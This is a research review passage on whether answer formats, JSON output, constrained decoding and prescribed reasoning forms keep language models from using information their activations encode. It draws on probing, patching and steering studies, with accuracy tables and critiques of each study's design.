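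### What the interventions changed

Ding and Zhang ran three interventions on Qwen2.5-7B to find out whether the model uses the direction. First, they took the main direction $V$ along which activations differ between a commonsense question and its reversal, and erased it. They measured the effect by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they differ:

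$$h' = h - VV^\top h, \qquad D_{\text{KL}}(p\,\|\,p') = \sum_t p(t)\,\log\frac{p(t)}{p'(t)}$$

Here $p$ and $p'$ are the model's probabilities for the next token $t$ after a question and after its reversal. Across 30 commonsense pairs, erasing the direction removed 96 percent of the divergence. Erasing a direction fitted on items with invented words removed 32 percent, and erasing a random direction removed none of it.

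The direction therefore affects the output, at least on commonsense pairs. But the researchers erased it at layer 27, the model's last, which is followed only by the map to token scores. Removing the main difference between two activations there almost has to remove the difference between their outputs, so the test doesn't show that earlier layers use the direction to work out an answer. It also didn't include the anti-commonsense items on which the gap appeared.

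The second intervention pushed activations along the same direction, up to two standard deviations above the average for commonsense items. Accuracy on the 80 anti-commonsense items was 0.500 before the intervention and stayed between 0.487 and 0.512 with it. With so few items, Ding and Zhang could not have detected a change smaller than about ten points. They treat the result as a failure to find an effect, not as evidence that there is none.

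For the third, they took 42 anti-commonsense items the model had answered wrongly and replaced the whole activation vector at the last token with one from a commonsense item it had answered correctly. This corrected 24 of the 42 answers (57 percent). A vector from a random item corrected 13, and adding the average difference between the two groups corrected 8.

The choice of layer again undermines this as evidence that the model can answer correctly once it has the right internal state. After the last layer, the next token depends only on the vector that the researchers replaced, so the patched model gives the donor's answer. The 57 percent therefore mostly measures how often the donor's answer was right for the new question. Patching at an earlier layer, where the model still had processing to do, would have been more informative. None of the three interventions shows that the model held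 the answer to a particular anti-commonsense item and failed to use it.

### The same prompts with different answer formats

The study's comparison of answer formats bears most directly on scaffolds. Ding and Zhang changed only the final request in each prompt. The plain version is a yes-or-no question about whether one thing caused the other, and a variant asks whether it is a *real* cause. Two intermediate formats, "bridge" and "arrow", express the relation as an arrow between the variables. The most structured format gives a choice between an arrow from the stated cause to the effect and an arrow the other way. The table shows accuracy on the 80 anti-commonsense items.

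| Answer format | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|
| Yes/no, "real" cause | 0.113 | 0.237 |
| Yes/no, plain question | 0.263 | 0.688 |
| Bridge | 0.588 | 0.887 |
| Arrow | 0.713 | 0.975 |
| Choice between two arrows | 0.988 | 1.000 |

The smaller model went from about a quarter right to almost all right with the same evidence. The larger one did much better on the plain question, and its scores rose across the versions in the same order. Qwen2.5-72B scored 0.850 when asked about causes in the stated graph and 0.963 when asked about direct effects.

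Wrong yes/no answers were often confident. In a separate run of the plain question, Qwen2.5-7B put more than 97 percent of the probability on one of the two words for 41 percent of items, and its average probability for the correct "yes" was only 0.203. It also did poorly in other two-way formats, scoring below 0.4 with true/false, with the Chinese words for yes and no, and with a choice between "A. Yes" and "B. No".

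The near-perfect score for the two arrows should be discounted somewhat, because the correct arrow was always option A and a model that always picked A would have scored 1.000. Qwen2.5-7B doesn't always pick A, since "A. Yes" was also the correct option in the version on which it scored below 0.4. But that version asked which statement was more *plausible*, and a model could reasonably choose B when the statement is that ear shape affects tar deposits. Swapping the order of the arrows on half the items would have shown whether a preference for A explained the score.

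The questions in the two formats also differ in meaning. Someone who has just read a story about ear shape and tar could fairly answer no when asked whether ear shape is a *real* cause of tar deposits. A choice between two arrows removes that option, because neither arrow is true of the real world and only one matches the story. The improvement to 0.850 when the question mentioned the graph fits this reading. In another test, Ding and Zhang took the arrow that Qwen2.5-7B had chosen correctly, wrote it as a sentence and put it back into the prompt. The rate of yes answers to the "real cause" question stayed at 0.113, which also suggests that the model was answering about the real world.

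Even with these caveats, the result is evidence against the hypothesis that tighter structure keeps a model from using what it represents. The information was missing from the model's terse yes/no answers but appeared when the model was given a more structured choice. In the factual studies, by contrast, a multiple-choice format seemed to stop a model from computing the answer. Because yes/no is also a required format, the study supports a narrower claim, that a required format can suppress information if it fits the question badly.

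### Worked examples and the cut-off for yes

Chain of thought also raised the score on the "real cause" question, where the right answer was always yes. Qwen2.5-7B's rate of yes answers rose from 0.113 to 0.787, and Qwen2.5-14B's rose from 0.100 to 0.738. Sampling several chains and taking the majority answer gave 0.825 for the 7B model and 0.688 for the 14B model.

Ding and Zhang attribute the gain to a general rule in these prompts' worked examples. When Qwen2.5-7B generated its reply freely instead of choosing between two words, its rate was only 0.100. The examples may have taught the model to answer from the story, which would raise the score even if reasoning didn't help it retrieve anything. The result is still the opposite of what the hypothesis predicts, but it is weak evidence that free-form reasoning recovers unused information.

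A simpler remedy is to move the cut-off between yes and no, as Villuri and colleagues did for the small model that always said yes. Ding and Zhang report a similar adjustment. On their calibration items, the difference between Qwen2.5-7B's scores for yes and no separated the two classes perfectly, but only with the cut-off set where "yes" was several hundred times less likely than "no". Using that cut-off raised the yes-rate on the test items. Ding and Zhang dismiss this as an artefact of the fitting method, but the perfect separation suggests that the information reached the output scores and was then overridden by a strong bias towards "no". The test items can't confirm this because the right answer to every one is yes, so any shift towards yes improves the score.

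A threshold does not explain every such gap. Villuri and colleagues also asked a model to judge statements about where an ant ends up after a series of moves on a grid. On short paths, the probe reached 0.70 and the model's own yes/no scores reached 0.59. On paths too long for the model to follow without writing anything down, both were close to chance.

### Multi-step scaffolds on the same benchmark

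The answer formats change only the last line of the prompt. Other researchers have used CLadder to compare direct answers with scaffolds that prescribe the whole procedure. They did not use probes, so their results cannot show whether a model has lost information or still has it but fails to use it.

Yu and Zhou tested a five-step scaffold on commonsense questions about interventions. The model had to list the causal graph as arrows, write the intervention in formal notation and give its answer in a strict format. Average accuracy over five models fell from 62.6 percent with one-word answers to 57.2 percent with the scaffold. Accuracy dropped by 10 to 13 points in Phi-3-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B, but rose from 63.2 to 68.0 percent in Qwen2.5-7B and from 59.6 to 61.2 percent in Mistral-7B. Unreadable answers may explain part of the loss in Llama, where they made up 11 percent of its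 answers, but not in Qwen2.5-14B, which gave almost none.

They also tried CausalCoT, the step-by-step prompt that Jin and colleagues designed for CLadder. It produced no readable answer in 48 percent of cases, so the average accuracy of 30.9 percent measures instruction-following more than causal reasoning.

CausalCoT's effect on stronger models has changed over time. In the original tests, it raised GPT-4's accuracy on anti-commonsense items from 60.5 to 70.1 percent. Shrestha, Malberg and Groh (2025), in *From Causal Parrots to Causal Prophets?*, repeated the comparison with GPT-4o on 1,000 anti-commonsense questions of their own. Accuracy was 82.4 percent with a plain prompt, 83.7 percent with an instruction to think step by step, and 80.2 percent with CausalCoT's six steps. The differences between these three results are small enough that they could be due to chance.

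The loss was larger on counterfactual questions, which ask what would have happened otherwise. On these questions, the scaffold lowered accuracy from 68.8 to 63.3 percent. But when GPT-4o proposed several candidates for each difficult step and kept the one it rated highest, the same six steps raised accuracy to 75.4 percent. The steps alone therefore don't explain the loss, which may come from committing to the first attempt at each one.

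Models trained to reason do well with a structured prompt, even when the story contradicts common sense. Vamosi gave Qwen3-32B and a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 a prompt close to CausalCoT, with a warning that answers might contradict common sense. Qwen3-32B scored 84.7 percent on anti-commonsense items and 85.0 percent on commonsense ones, while the distilled DeepSeek-R1 scored 79.4 and 77.6 percent.

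By October 2026, GPT-5.5 with reasoning scored 95.2 percent on the anti-commonsense items (Clarke, Karn and colleagues, 2026, *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs*). On 9,866 new CLadder questions, reasoning raised its accuracy from 81.4 to 94.7 percent, while four small and mid-sized open models scored between 52 and 64 percent. The yes/no failures in *Causal Tongue-Tie* are therefore typical of older open models and may not extend to current ones.

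High scores on CLadder do not prove causal reasoning either. Clarke and colleagues trained a simple classifier that scored 87 percent using only surface features, such as a question's length and the first probabilities it mentions. When they removed numbers needed to calculate the answer, language models still scored 11 to 21 points above chance. A probe or a model could use the same shortcuts to answer correctly without relying on the causal links in the story.

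## Reasoning inside JSON and other required formats

Programs that call a language model usually need replies they can read automatically. The most common format is JSON, which is text organized into named fields, such as `{"reasoning": "...", "answer": 460}`. Requiring such a format is a mild scaffold because it fixes the layout of a reply but, in principle, not its content. On yes/no questions about causes, changing the answer format moved accuracy by tens of points, but it also changed the meaning of the question. With JSON, researchers can vary the format while keeping the question fixed, and many have done so.

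Their studies measure outputs only, so they can't tell lost information from unused information.

### The 2024 dispute

*Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024) compared free-form answers with answers under three levels of format restriction. The strictest was JSON mode, a provider setting that makes the model return valid JSON. The middle level was an instruction to use a given format, which the model could fail to follow. At the loosest level, the model answered in ordinary language and converted its answer to the format in a second step.

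"Let Me Speak Freely?" tested five models on three reasoning tasks: school mathematics, joining the last letters of a list of names, and tracking shuffled objects. Models generally scored lower under stricter formats. On school mathematics, Llama-3-8B scored 75.1 percent in plain text, 64.7 percent when asked for JSON and 48.9 percent when the prompt also specified the fields. Under the same three conditions, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 76.0, 74.7 and 49.3 percent, while Gemini 1.5 Flash stayed at 89 to 90 percent. Claude 3 Haiku fell from 87.0 to 23.4 percent when the prompt specified the fields, but about 60 percent of its JSON replies on this task were unreadable, which probably accounts for most of the fall. Unreadable replies can't explain every loss, because Llama-3-8B's JSON on the last-letter task was almost always readable and still scored 38 points below its plain text.

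On most of the classification tasks, by contrast, JSON mode was competitive with free text, and it clearly helped Gemini 1.5 Flash choose among 49 medical diagnoses. Tam and colleagues suggest that narrowing the possible answers reduces mistakes in selecting one.

On the last-letter task, every JSON-mode reply from GPT-3.5 Turbo put the answer field before the reason field, so the reasoning came too late to affect the answer. This test therefore compared chain of thought with direct answering, not one layout with another. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) reports that instructions in a long system prompt can have the same effect. The strictness of the format alone doesn't predict the loss either. On the same task, GPT-4o mini scored 83.1 percent in free-form text, 76.0 percent in JSON mode and 86.1 percent under a newer setting that enforces a complete schema (a specification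 of the fields and their types).

The best-known reply came from .txt, which sells structured-generation software and so has a commercial interest in the answer. In *Say What You Mean*, Will Kurt first objected that the prompts were unequal. One JSON-mode prompt told Llama-3-8B that it must "use the tool", without naming a tool, mentioning JSON or listing the fields. Kurt also criticised the use of a second language model to extract answers from free text. Free-form scores depend heavily on how leniently answers are extracted. On one set of recorded replies, accuracy was 35 percent with a strict text pattern, 57 percent with the second model, and 61 percent with a set of looser patterns.

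Kurt reran the three tasks with better prompts, and structured output scored slightly higher on each: 78 against 77 percent on mathematics, 77 against 73 on last letters and 44 against 41 on shuffled objects. The last-letter test has 150 questions, so the four-point gap is six answers. The "unstructured" figure for that task also comes from a prompt that asked for JSON without enforcing it. The rerun is good evidence that enforcing the format need not lower accuracy, but it doesn't isolate the effect of asking for JSON.

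### How constrained decoding works

The usual way to enforce a format is *constrained decoding*. Before each token, the software works out which tokens could continue a valid reply, sets the probability of all others to zero, and rescales the rest. If $V_t$ is the set of allowed tokens at step $t$ and $x_{<t}$ is the text so far, then

$$p_C(x_t \mid x_{<t}) = \frac{p(x_t \mid x_{<t})\,\mathbf{1}[x_t \in V_t]}{Z_t}, \qquad Z_t = \sum_{s \in V_t} p(s \mid x_{<t})$$

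Suppose that the answer field must hold a whole number, and that the model is about to fill it. It gives probability 0.60 to "about", 0.30 to "4" and 0.10 to "7". No whole number begins with "about", so the software masks that token. $Z_t$ is 0.40, and the other two probabilities become 0.75 and 0.25. (The numbers are invented.)

The mask acts after the model has computed its scores for the next token, so the activations at that step are the same with and without it. The mask can stop the model from expressing information at that step but can't erase it, though the tokens it allows affect later steps. A request for JSON in the prompt, by contrast, can change the activations from the start of the reply. A drop in performance is therefore more likely to reflect information the model holds but can't use if the mask caused it than if the prompt did.

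Masking is harmless under certain conditions. Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, take the reasoning as already written and assume that the format allows the correct answer $Y^*$. The probability of producing that answer is then

$$p_C(Y^*) = \frac{p(Y^*)}{\prod_t Z_t} \geq p(Y^*)$$

because no $Z_t$ exceeds 1. The proof treats the correct answer as one exact string, so a right answer in other words counts as wrong. It also gives no guarantee when the mask covers the reasoning itself, since a format can exclude good lines of reasoning as well as bad ones. In their experiments on the last-letter task, six Qwen models reasoned freely before a second model extracted the answer, and enforcement at that second step raised accuracy by 3 to 6 points. But the mask also required exactly four letters, which gave the software information about the answer.

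### Formats with no room for reasoning

*CRANE* (Banerjee, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) proves that a format that allows only a final answer limits what a model can compute. If a *grammar*, the set of rules defining valid output, allows only a finite list of replies such as "yes" and "no", the model writes at most a fixed number of tokens, however long the question is. Earlier work had shown that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can compute no more in one step than a circuit in the class $TC^0$. These circuits have a fixed depth, however large the input, and consist of gates that switch on when enough of their inputs are on.

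Some simple problems probably lie outside that class. One is deciding whether a network of one-way links contains a route from one point to another. If a fixed-depth transformer could always answer this in one word, $TC^0$ would equal a larger class called $NL$, which complexity theorists widely believe to be false. Intermediate tokens remove the limit, because each one lets a suitably built model carry out and record another step of the calculation. Banerjee and colleagues therefore replace a restrictive grammar $G$ with

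$$G_a \rightarrow R\,G$$

where $R$ generates the reasoning and $G$ still governs the final answer.

The theorem doesn't cover a JSON object with an open-ended reasoning field, because that format allows infinitely many replies. It also describes a model that never computes the answer, rather than one that computes the answer but fails to use it.

The practical method, also called CRANE, lets the model write freely until it produces an opening marker, then enforces the grammar until a closing marker. On math problems with variables in place of numbers, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 29 percent with the grammar enforced throughout, 29 percent with unconstrained chain of thought and 38 percent with CRANE. Part of the gain over chain of thought came from fewer syntax errors, since 18 percent of the unconstrained answers were invalid expressions, compared with 6 percent for CRANE. *Thinking Before Constraining*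 (2026) also delays enforcement until the reasoning is complete.

Fan (2026), in *Capacity, Not Format*, found that including a reasoning field can greatly affect accuracy. On 100 hard competition problems, GPT-4o scored 56.3 percent in free-form text, 17.0 percent when asked for JSON with only an answer field, and 58.7 percent when the JSON also had a reasoning field. The JSON syntax itself apparently did not lower accuracy. Three other models lost at most about 5 points with the answer-only version, but nothing enforced the format, so they may have written their reasoning outside it. When GPT-4o mini was forced to submit its answer through a function call, in practice it wrote only the call's arguments, and its accuracy fell from 60 to 10 percent.

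Fan's longest schema is closer to a full scaffold, with fields for understanding the problem, known values, an approach and verified steps. As a control, Fan also prompted for the same steps in ordinary prose.

| Model | Free-form reasoning | Same steps in prose | Same steps in JSON |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.3 | 89.0 | 88.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 88.7 | 80.7 | 52.5 |
| GPT-4o mini | 62.3 | 53.7 | 34.3 |

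Prescribing the steps lowered the two weaker models' accuracy by 8 or 9 points, and putting those steps into JSON lowered it by another 19 to 28. Much of Haiku's loss came from the limit on reply length, which cut off 49 percent of its JSON replies. Raising the limit from 2,048 to 8,192 tokens brought its accuracy up to 84.0 percent. The limit cut off none of GPT-4o mini's replies, and raising it barely improved that model's accuracy.

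A schema can also be detailed without lowering accuracy. *Prove What You Can* (2026) put a free-text reasoning field at the start of each goal, derivation and verdict in a logic task. On recent models, accuracy was within 0.1 points of plain chain of thought on one dataset and 0.4 to 1.4 points higher on the others.

### Prompt cost and decoder cost

*The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) is the most thorough attempt to find the source of the loss. It defines the *format tax* as performance in free-form text minus performance in the required format. The paper tests six open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, and four closed ones on competition mathematics, graduate-level science questions, logic puzzles and open-ended writing. The required formats are JSON, XML, Markdown and LaTeX. The sample formats put the reasoning before the answer, which rules out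 the answer-first order that hurt GPT-3.5 Turbo. Correct answers count even if the format is broken.

The comparisons with free-form text covered six open-weight models on the three reasoning tasks, using four formats, each with and without enforcement. Of these 144 comparisons, accuracy was significantly worse in 72 and significantly better in 4. Losses were most common in mathematics, occurring in 40 of its 48 comparisons.

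Lee and colleagues ran the same prompt with constrained decoding on and off to separate the effect of requesting a format from the effect of enforcing it. Of the 72 combinations of model, task and format, 39 showed a significant effect. In 36 of those, the prompt alone produced it, and in the other 3, a loss appeared only under enforcement. On average, the prompt lowered accuracy by 3.9 points. Enforcement lowered it by another 1.6, from 57.3 to 55.7 percent, but raised the share of valid replies from 55.7 to 92.2 percent.

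The next table shows the change from free-form accuracy, averaged over the three reasoning tasks. It covers several prompt variants, so the figures differ slightly from the averages above.

| Model | Free-form accuracy | Format requested | Format requested and enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 67.1 | −5.8 | −8.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.5 | −6.6 | −8.7 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 72.7 | −0.9 | −2.3 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 67.7 | −3.5 | −6.7 |
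| SmolLM3-3B | 42.9 | −3.4 | −4.8 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 56.2 | −4.9 | −4.3 |
| GPT-5 nano (closed) | 61.9 | −5.2 | −8.0 |
| GPT-5.4 nano (closed) | 70.8 | +2.5 | −15.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (closed) | 78.6 | +1.2 | +1.6 (JSON only) |
| Grok 4.1 Fast (closed) | 72.9 | +2.5 | +4.3 (JSON only) |

Three of the four closed models did no worse when the prompt only requested a format, and some did better. GPT-5.4 nano scored 13.5 points higher on logic puzzles with JSON, apparently because the template led it to apply the constraints more reliably. The result for Claude Haiku 4.5 doesn't contradict Fan's, because Lee and colleagues used a simpler schema and allowed 8,192 tokens.

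The exception is GPT-5.4 nano under enforcement. Its mathematics score fell by 59 points with XML and 29 with LaTeX, but rose slightly with JSON. It wrote filler such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints" instead of an answer. The older GPT-5 nano scored 86.7 percent with the same XML prompt and constraint, compared with 29.5 percent for the newer model. Lee and colleagues think the newer model's training for structured output concentrated on JSON. Enforcement clearly caused the drop, because the same formats lowered the model's score by less than 3 points without it. But the model's replies also shrank from 130–200 tokens to 50–90, so it probably skipped the calculation rather than suppressing a finished result.

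Other tests also suggest that enforcing a format hurts accuracy more than asking for it does. In *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), asking for JSON changed the accuracy of three models by between −5.7 and +3.4 points. Enforcing it lowered accuracy by a further 1.2 points on Qwen3-8B, 4.4 on gpt-oss-20b and 25.3 on Llama-3.1-8B. Ray (2026), in *The Constraint Tax*, had Qwen2.5-1.5B turn requests into calendar entries. The model got 91.5 percent right when the prompt asked for JSON and 48.0 percent under an enforced schema. Nearly all the additional errors were wrong durations, such as 180 minutes for a 30-minute meeting.

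Ray's result is odd because every reply in both conditions was valid JSON of the right form. A mask that removes only invalid tokens should hardly change the answers when the replies are already valid. The enforced grammar may have been stricter than the validity check, for instance about spacing or field order, or the two set-ups may have differed in some other way. The decoder's share of the loss therefore depends on the model and the software, and the finding that the prompt causes most of the loss applies best to the open-weight models that Lee and colleagues tested.

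### Reasoning first, formatting afterwards

It is less clear how a format request lowers accuracy. Lee and colleagues found that 71 percent of the structured replies were shorter than the free-form replies to the same questions, with a median difference of 162 tokens. Right answers became wrong most often when the two replies differed most in length, whether the structured one was longer or shorter. This suggests the request alters how the model works through the problem. But they randomly sampled each reply only once, so two free-form runs would also have disagreed on some questions.

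If models do worse because they have to reason and format at the same time, separating the two steps should help. In one version, the model answered freely, and a second call put its answer into the required format. Accuracy improved significantly over the single call in 42 of 72 comparisons and worsened in 2, with an average gain of 6.8 points. On science questions, OLMo 3.1 32B scored 8 points higher with two calls than with free-form text alone. The second call also included the question, so the model could correct mistakes while reformatting, which may explain some of the gain.

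The other version kept a single call but turned on the model's reasoning mode, so it wrote a chain of thought before the formatted reply. With reasoning off, format requirements lowered Qwen3-8B's scores by about 5 points on science, 8 on mathematics and 11 on logic puzzles. With reasoning on for both, its formatted answers scored 1 or 2 points higher than its free-form ones. Across the open-weight models, reasoning significantly improved results in 43 of 72 comparisons and worsened them in 11. Reasoning didn't help with writing, where requiring LaTeX lowered quality even after the researchers stripped out the markup.

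With reasoning on, accuracy recovered to about the level it had without the format request, even though the request was in the prompt throughout. This is evidence against the idea that a format request stops a model from using what it represents.

Fan found a similar recovery when models reasoned first and formatted later in the same reply. GPT-4o mini's score rose from 37.4 to 56.7 percent, compared with 59.6 percent in free-form text. Stronger models have less accuracy to recover. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 96.2 percent on competition problems in free-form text and 91.0 percent in JSON, a difference of seven problems out of 133 that could be due to chance.

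Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Impact of Structured Output Format on Large Language Models*, doubt that many of the reported effects come from the format. They studied GPT-4o in 48 scenarios drawn from eight reasoning tasks. By ordinary scores, structured output seemed to help in some scenarios, hurt in others and make no difference in the rest. They then used causal inference to decide between five possible causal structures, including some in which the instructions or the output format affects the result and one in which neither does.

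They found no causal effect of the format in 43 of the 48 scenarios. Three of the other five had more complicated structures in which the specific instructions also played a part. OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model, was less sensitive to format than GPT-4o or GPT-4.1. Task difficulty may explain some of the disagreement with other studies. In Fan's tests, JSON changed GPT-4o's score by only 2 points on school mathematics but lowered it by 12 on competition problems.

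### Evidence from inside the models

Fan describes the mathematical knowledge of weaker models under JSON as "not absent but *inaccessible*", meaning that the format stops a model from using what it represents. The only evidence for this is that accuracy recovers when formatting comes later. Accuracy would also recover if the model needed free-form steps to compute the answer and didn't yet have it when filling in the fields. Fan worked with closed models and notes that investigating the mechanism would require access to internal representations. Lee and colleagues had that access for six models but measured only the models' written outputs.

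No published study seems to have fitted probes to a model's activations while it reasoned inside JSON or under a decoding mask. The closest is *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026), which studies multiple-choice questions that require a letter as the answer. It treats choosing an option and attaching the letter as two stages, and uses linear probes to test whether the chosen option can be decoded from the model's activations before it writes the letter. The probes predict the option the model treats as correct, so they can locate its decision but can't reveal a right answer that it failed to give.

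*Language model capabilities fail in a shared, predictable order under compression* (2026) describes experiments that randomly damaged models' weights, the learned numbers that determine their computation. As the damage increased, answers inside a JSON template failed first, then bare answers, then choices from a list. In a function-calling task, 68.4 percent of the errors caused by damage were format failures, and 77.4 percent of those still had the right function and arguments. This is the reverse of Ray's calendar entries, which were perfectly formatted but had the wrong content. JSON answers remained more fragile than bare ones even when the scoring ignored the template, and the study does not establish why.

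In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, researchers asked models for a direct answer and rotated one hidden state per question along directions derived from chains of thought. This produced the right answer more often than the original chains did, with far fewer tokens. The models still wrote out steps where a question required them, so the edit may have started a calculation rather than released an answer the model already had. Making the same edit while a model fills in a JSON answer field, with no room for further steps, would better distinguish these possibilities.

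## Prompts that dictate a form of logic

Some prompts tell the model which kind of inference to use, even one that doesn't suit the problem, whereas a request for JSON only fixes the layout of the reply. If scaffolds stop models from using what they represent, an unsuitable instruction should clearly hurt performance, because a model that follows it will approach the problem in the wrong way. In the main study of such prompts, however, models usually ignored the instruction and reasoned in the way that suited the problem.

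### Mismatched instructions

*Deduction* means deriving a conclusion that must be true if its premises are. *Induction* means generalising from particular cases to a rule, and *abduction* means looking for the hypothesis that best explains some observations. In *Compliance versus Sensibility*, Tan, Valentino and colleagues (2026) wrote one prompt for each form and paired each with questions from four datasets. FOLIO calls for deduction, to decide whether a claim follows from stated premises. Another dataset calls for induction, to continue number sequences. αNLI calls for abduction, to choose the more plausible of two possible middles for a story, given its start and end. RECV contains claims to check against evidence, and its annotators labelled each one as a case for deduction or abduction.

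In one FOLIO question, the claim to judge is that Montana is home to the city of Missoula. A premise lists Missoula among Montana's cities, so the claim follows by deduction in a single step. The mismatched prompt told Llama-3.3-70B that it was a logician performing abductive reasoning and had to generate "the most probable and simplest hypothesis" to explain the observations. A model that followed this literally would look for an explanation of the premises, which doesn't help to judge the claim. Llama's reply said it would apply abductive reasoning, but it then argued deductively, citing the premise about Missoula and concluding that it supports the claim.

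The researchers had GPT-5.1 label the form of reasoning in each reply, except for its own replies, which Gemini 3 Flash labeled. GPT-5.1's labels matched those of human annotators on 89 percent of a 360-reply test set. A reply counted as sensible if its reasoning suited the task and compliant if it matched the instruction. Of all replies, 43.5 percent were sensible but not compliant, 18.6 percent were compliant but not sensible, and 5.7 percent were neither. The remaining third were both, which is possible only when the instruction suits the task. Two of the three instructions were wrong for any given question, so when the instruction was wrong, models used the suitable form roughly 65 percent of the time and the instructed form roughly 28 percent of the time.

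Compliance with the dictated form ranged from 65.1 percent in Llama-3.1-8B to 39 percent in Olmo 3 7B. A model that always used the suitable form would still comply about 33 percent of the time, so the instruction had little effect on Olmo's choice. GPT-5.1 used the suitable form most often, in 88.1 percent of replies. With reasoning mode on, the Qwen3 models used the suitable form more often and complied less often.

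### The cost in accuracy and confidence

The next table averages accuracy over the eight models for which Tan and colleagues give a full breakdown.

| Task and suitable form | Direct answer | Deductive prompt | Inductive prompt | Abductive prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FOLIO (deduction) | 65.1 | 73.6 | 69.2 | 69.2 |
| Number sequences (induction) | 53.1 | 66.6 | 62.8 | 63.7 |
| αNLI (abduction) | 75.4 | 67.2 | 70.3 | 74.1 |
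| αNLI without the two Olmo models | 77.9 | 79.8 | 78.3 | 79.3 |
| RECV (deduction or abduction) | 77.9 | 76.6 | 79.6 | 80.2 |

The form of reasoning assigned to a dataset only roughly predicts which prompt helps. On FOLIO, the unsuitable prompts scored about 4 points below the suitable one but 4 points above direct answers. On number sequences, the deductive prompt did best, mostly because Olmo 3.1 32B scored 81 percent with it and 57 percent with the inductive prompt. The inductive prompt suited none of the RECV questions, yet it beat the deductive prompt by 3 points.

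The losses on αNLI come entirely from the two Olmo models. Olmo 3 7B scored 60.0 percent with direct answers and 25.3 percent with the deductive prompt. Guessing between two options would give 50 percent, so many of its replies probably contained no readable choice. Strict deduction supports neither version of the story, so the model may have refused to pick one.

The loss of accuracy looks larger when the researchers sort replies by the form of reasoning the model actually used. On FOLIO, Gemini 3 Flash was right 87 to 89 percent of the time when it reasoned deductively, and 42 percent when it followed an instruction to use another form. But the questions on which a model uses an unsuitable form of reasoning may also be harder, and the judge may not recognise a flawed deduction as deduction. The table avoids both problems because the researchers tested every question with every prompt.

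Tan and colleagues also asked each open model whether its answer was true and recorded the probability it gave to "true". Among correct answers, this probability averaged 0.71 for compliant replies and 0.69 for noncompliant ones. Among wrong answers, the averages were 0.57 and 0.48. They interpret the lower confidence in noncompliant replies as a sign of internal conflict, but the differences are only 0.09 and 0.12 standard deviations. Most compliant replies also came from prompts that suited the task, so the prompt might explain the difference.

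### What the probes detected

The researchers then fitted linear probes to the open models' activations, averaged over the tokens of the question. The instruction comes earlier in the prompt, so it can influence these activations. The probes identified the instructed form almost perfectly, even in runs where the model did not follow it. They were less accurate at predicting whether the model would comply, or which form the judge would identify in the reply. Tan and colleagues conclude that models represent the instruction even when they don't follow it.

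Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, give reason to doubt that such probes detect reasoning at all. They gave Qwen3-14B 250 questions each from LogiQA 2.0 (deduction), ARC-Challenge (science questions, which they treat as induction) and αNLI (abduction), all with the same step-by-step prompt. A probe on the prompt's last token at layer 32 of 40 identified the form of reasoning with 100 percent accuracy. But each form came from its own dataset, so the probe could have succeeded by recognising the dataset instead. They investigated this possibility in four steps.

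1. They trained the same kind of probe to name the dataset. It also scored 100 percent, as it had to, because the two sets of labels are identical.
2. They trained a classifier on the number of answer options alone, which is two in αNLI and four in the others. It scored 33.3 percent, the level of chance. This figure looks like an error, since the number of options identifies every αNLI question and leaves a coin toss for the rest, which should give 66.7 percent.
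3. They left out αNLI and probed only the four-option questions. Accuracy stayed nearly perfect, so the number of options was not the only cue.
4. They removed everything that a linear model could predict from the dataset, the number of options and the length of the response. A new probe on what remained scored about 33.5 percent.

For the fourth step, let $f_i$ hold those three features for question $i$. A regression finds the matrix $B$ and vector $c$ that best predict the activation $h_i$ from $f_i$, and the probe then sees only the remainder:

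$$r_i = h_i - (B f_i + c)$$

Suppose one number in the activations averages 2 on LogiQA, 5 on ARC and 11 on αNLI (invented figures). The regression learns these averages from the dataset labels, and subtracting them leaves an average of about 0 for all three. *LEACE* (2023), a paper on erasing information from activations, proves that when every class has the same average activation, no linear predictor can achieve a lower loss than a constant guess. Probe accuracy was therefore practically certain to fall to chance, whatever the original probe had detected.

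If Qwen had a distinct representation of deduction, this correction would have removed it too, because all the deductive questions came from LogiQA. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that they may have removed genuine information, and they leave a milder correction, for option count and length only, to future work. Their experiment shows that a design with one dataset per form of reasoning can't separate reasoning from format, but the probe may still have detected more than format.

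The same objection applies to Tan and colleagues' probes, though more to some than to others. Each question appeared with all three instructions, so a probe could not identify the instructed form from the dataset. However, each instruction had fixed wording, so the probe only had to tell three texts apart. Testing it on reworded instructions would show whether it responds to more than the wording.

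Their other two probes are more vulnerable to confounding. The form that the judge saw usually matched the one that suited the dataset, so a probe could predict it partly by recognising the dataset. Compliance can also be predicted without any information about what the model decides. A classifier that predicted compliance only when the instructed form matched the suitable one would be right about 80 percent of the time. Tan and colleagues report no control for dataset or wording. *Do LLMs Know Internally When They Follow Instructions?* describes a similar limit. It found a direction that predicted whether a model would follow an instruction, but the direction worked only on new tasks, not on new types of instruction, and was more closely related to the phrasing of the prompt than to the difficulty of the task.

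In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) applied a better design to another property, whether a prompt comes from a test or an ordinary user. After a language model rewrote users' requests in exam format, a standard probe classified 94.5 percent of them as tests. Training a second probe on both formats for both kinds of prompt reduced the error to 7.2 percent. A probe can therefore rely on format even when the activations contain a better signal. However, both sets of user requests came from the same collection, which the second probe may have learned to recognise. An equivalent test for reasoning would use deductive, inductive and abductive questions with the same layout and vocabulary.

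### Steering between forms of reasoning

Steering could show whether these directions affect reasoning, but the evidence is thin. Sahoo and colleagues took up to 15 questions that Qwen3-14B had answered wrongly and added the difference between two forms' average activations to the model's activations. This corrected 40.0 percent of the answers, compared with 31.7 percent for random directions of the same size. The difference was not significant ($p = 0.286$), but a test this small could easily miss a real effect, since the gap on 15 questions is little more than one answer.

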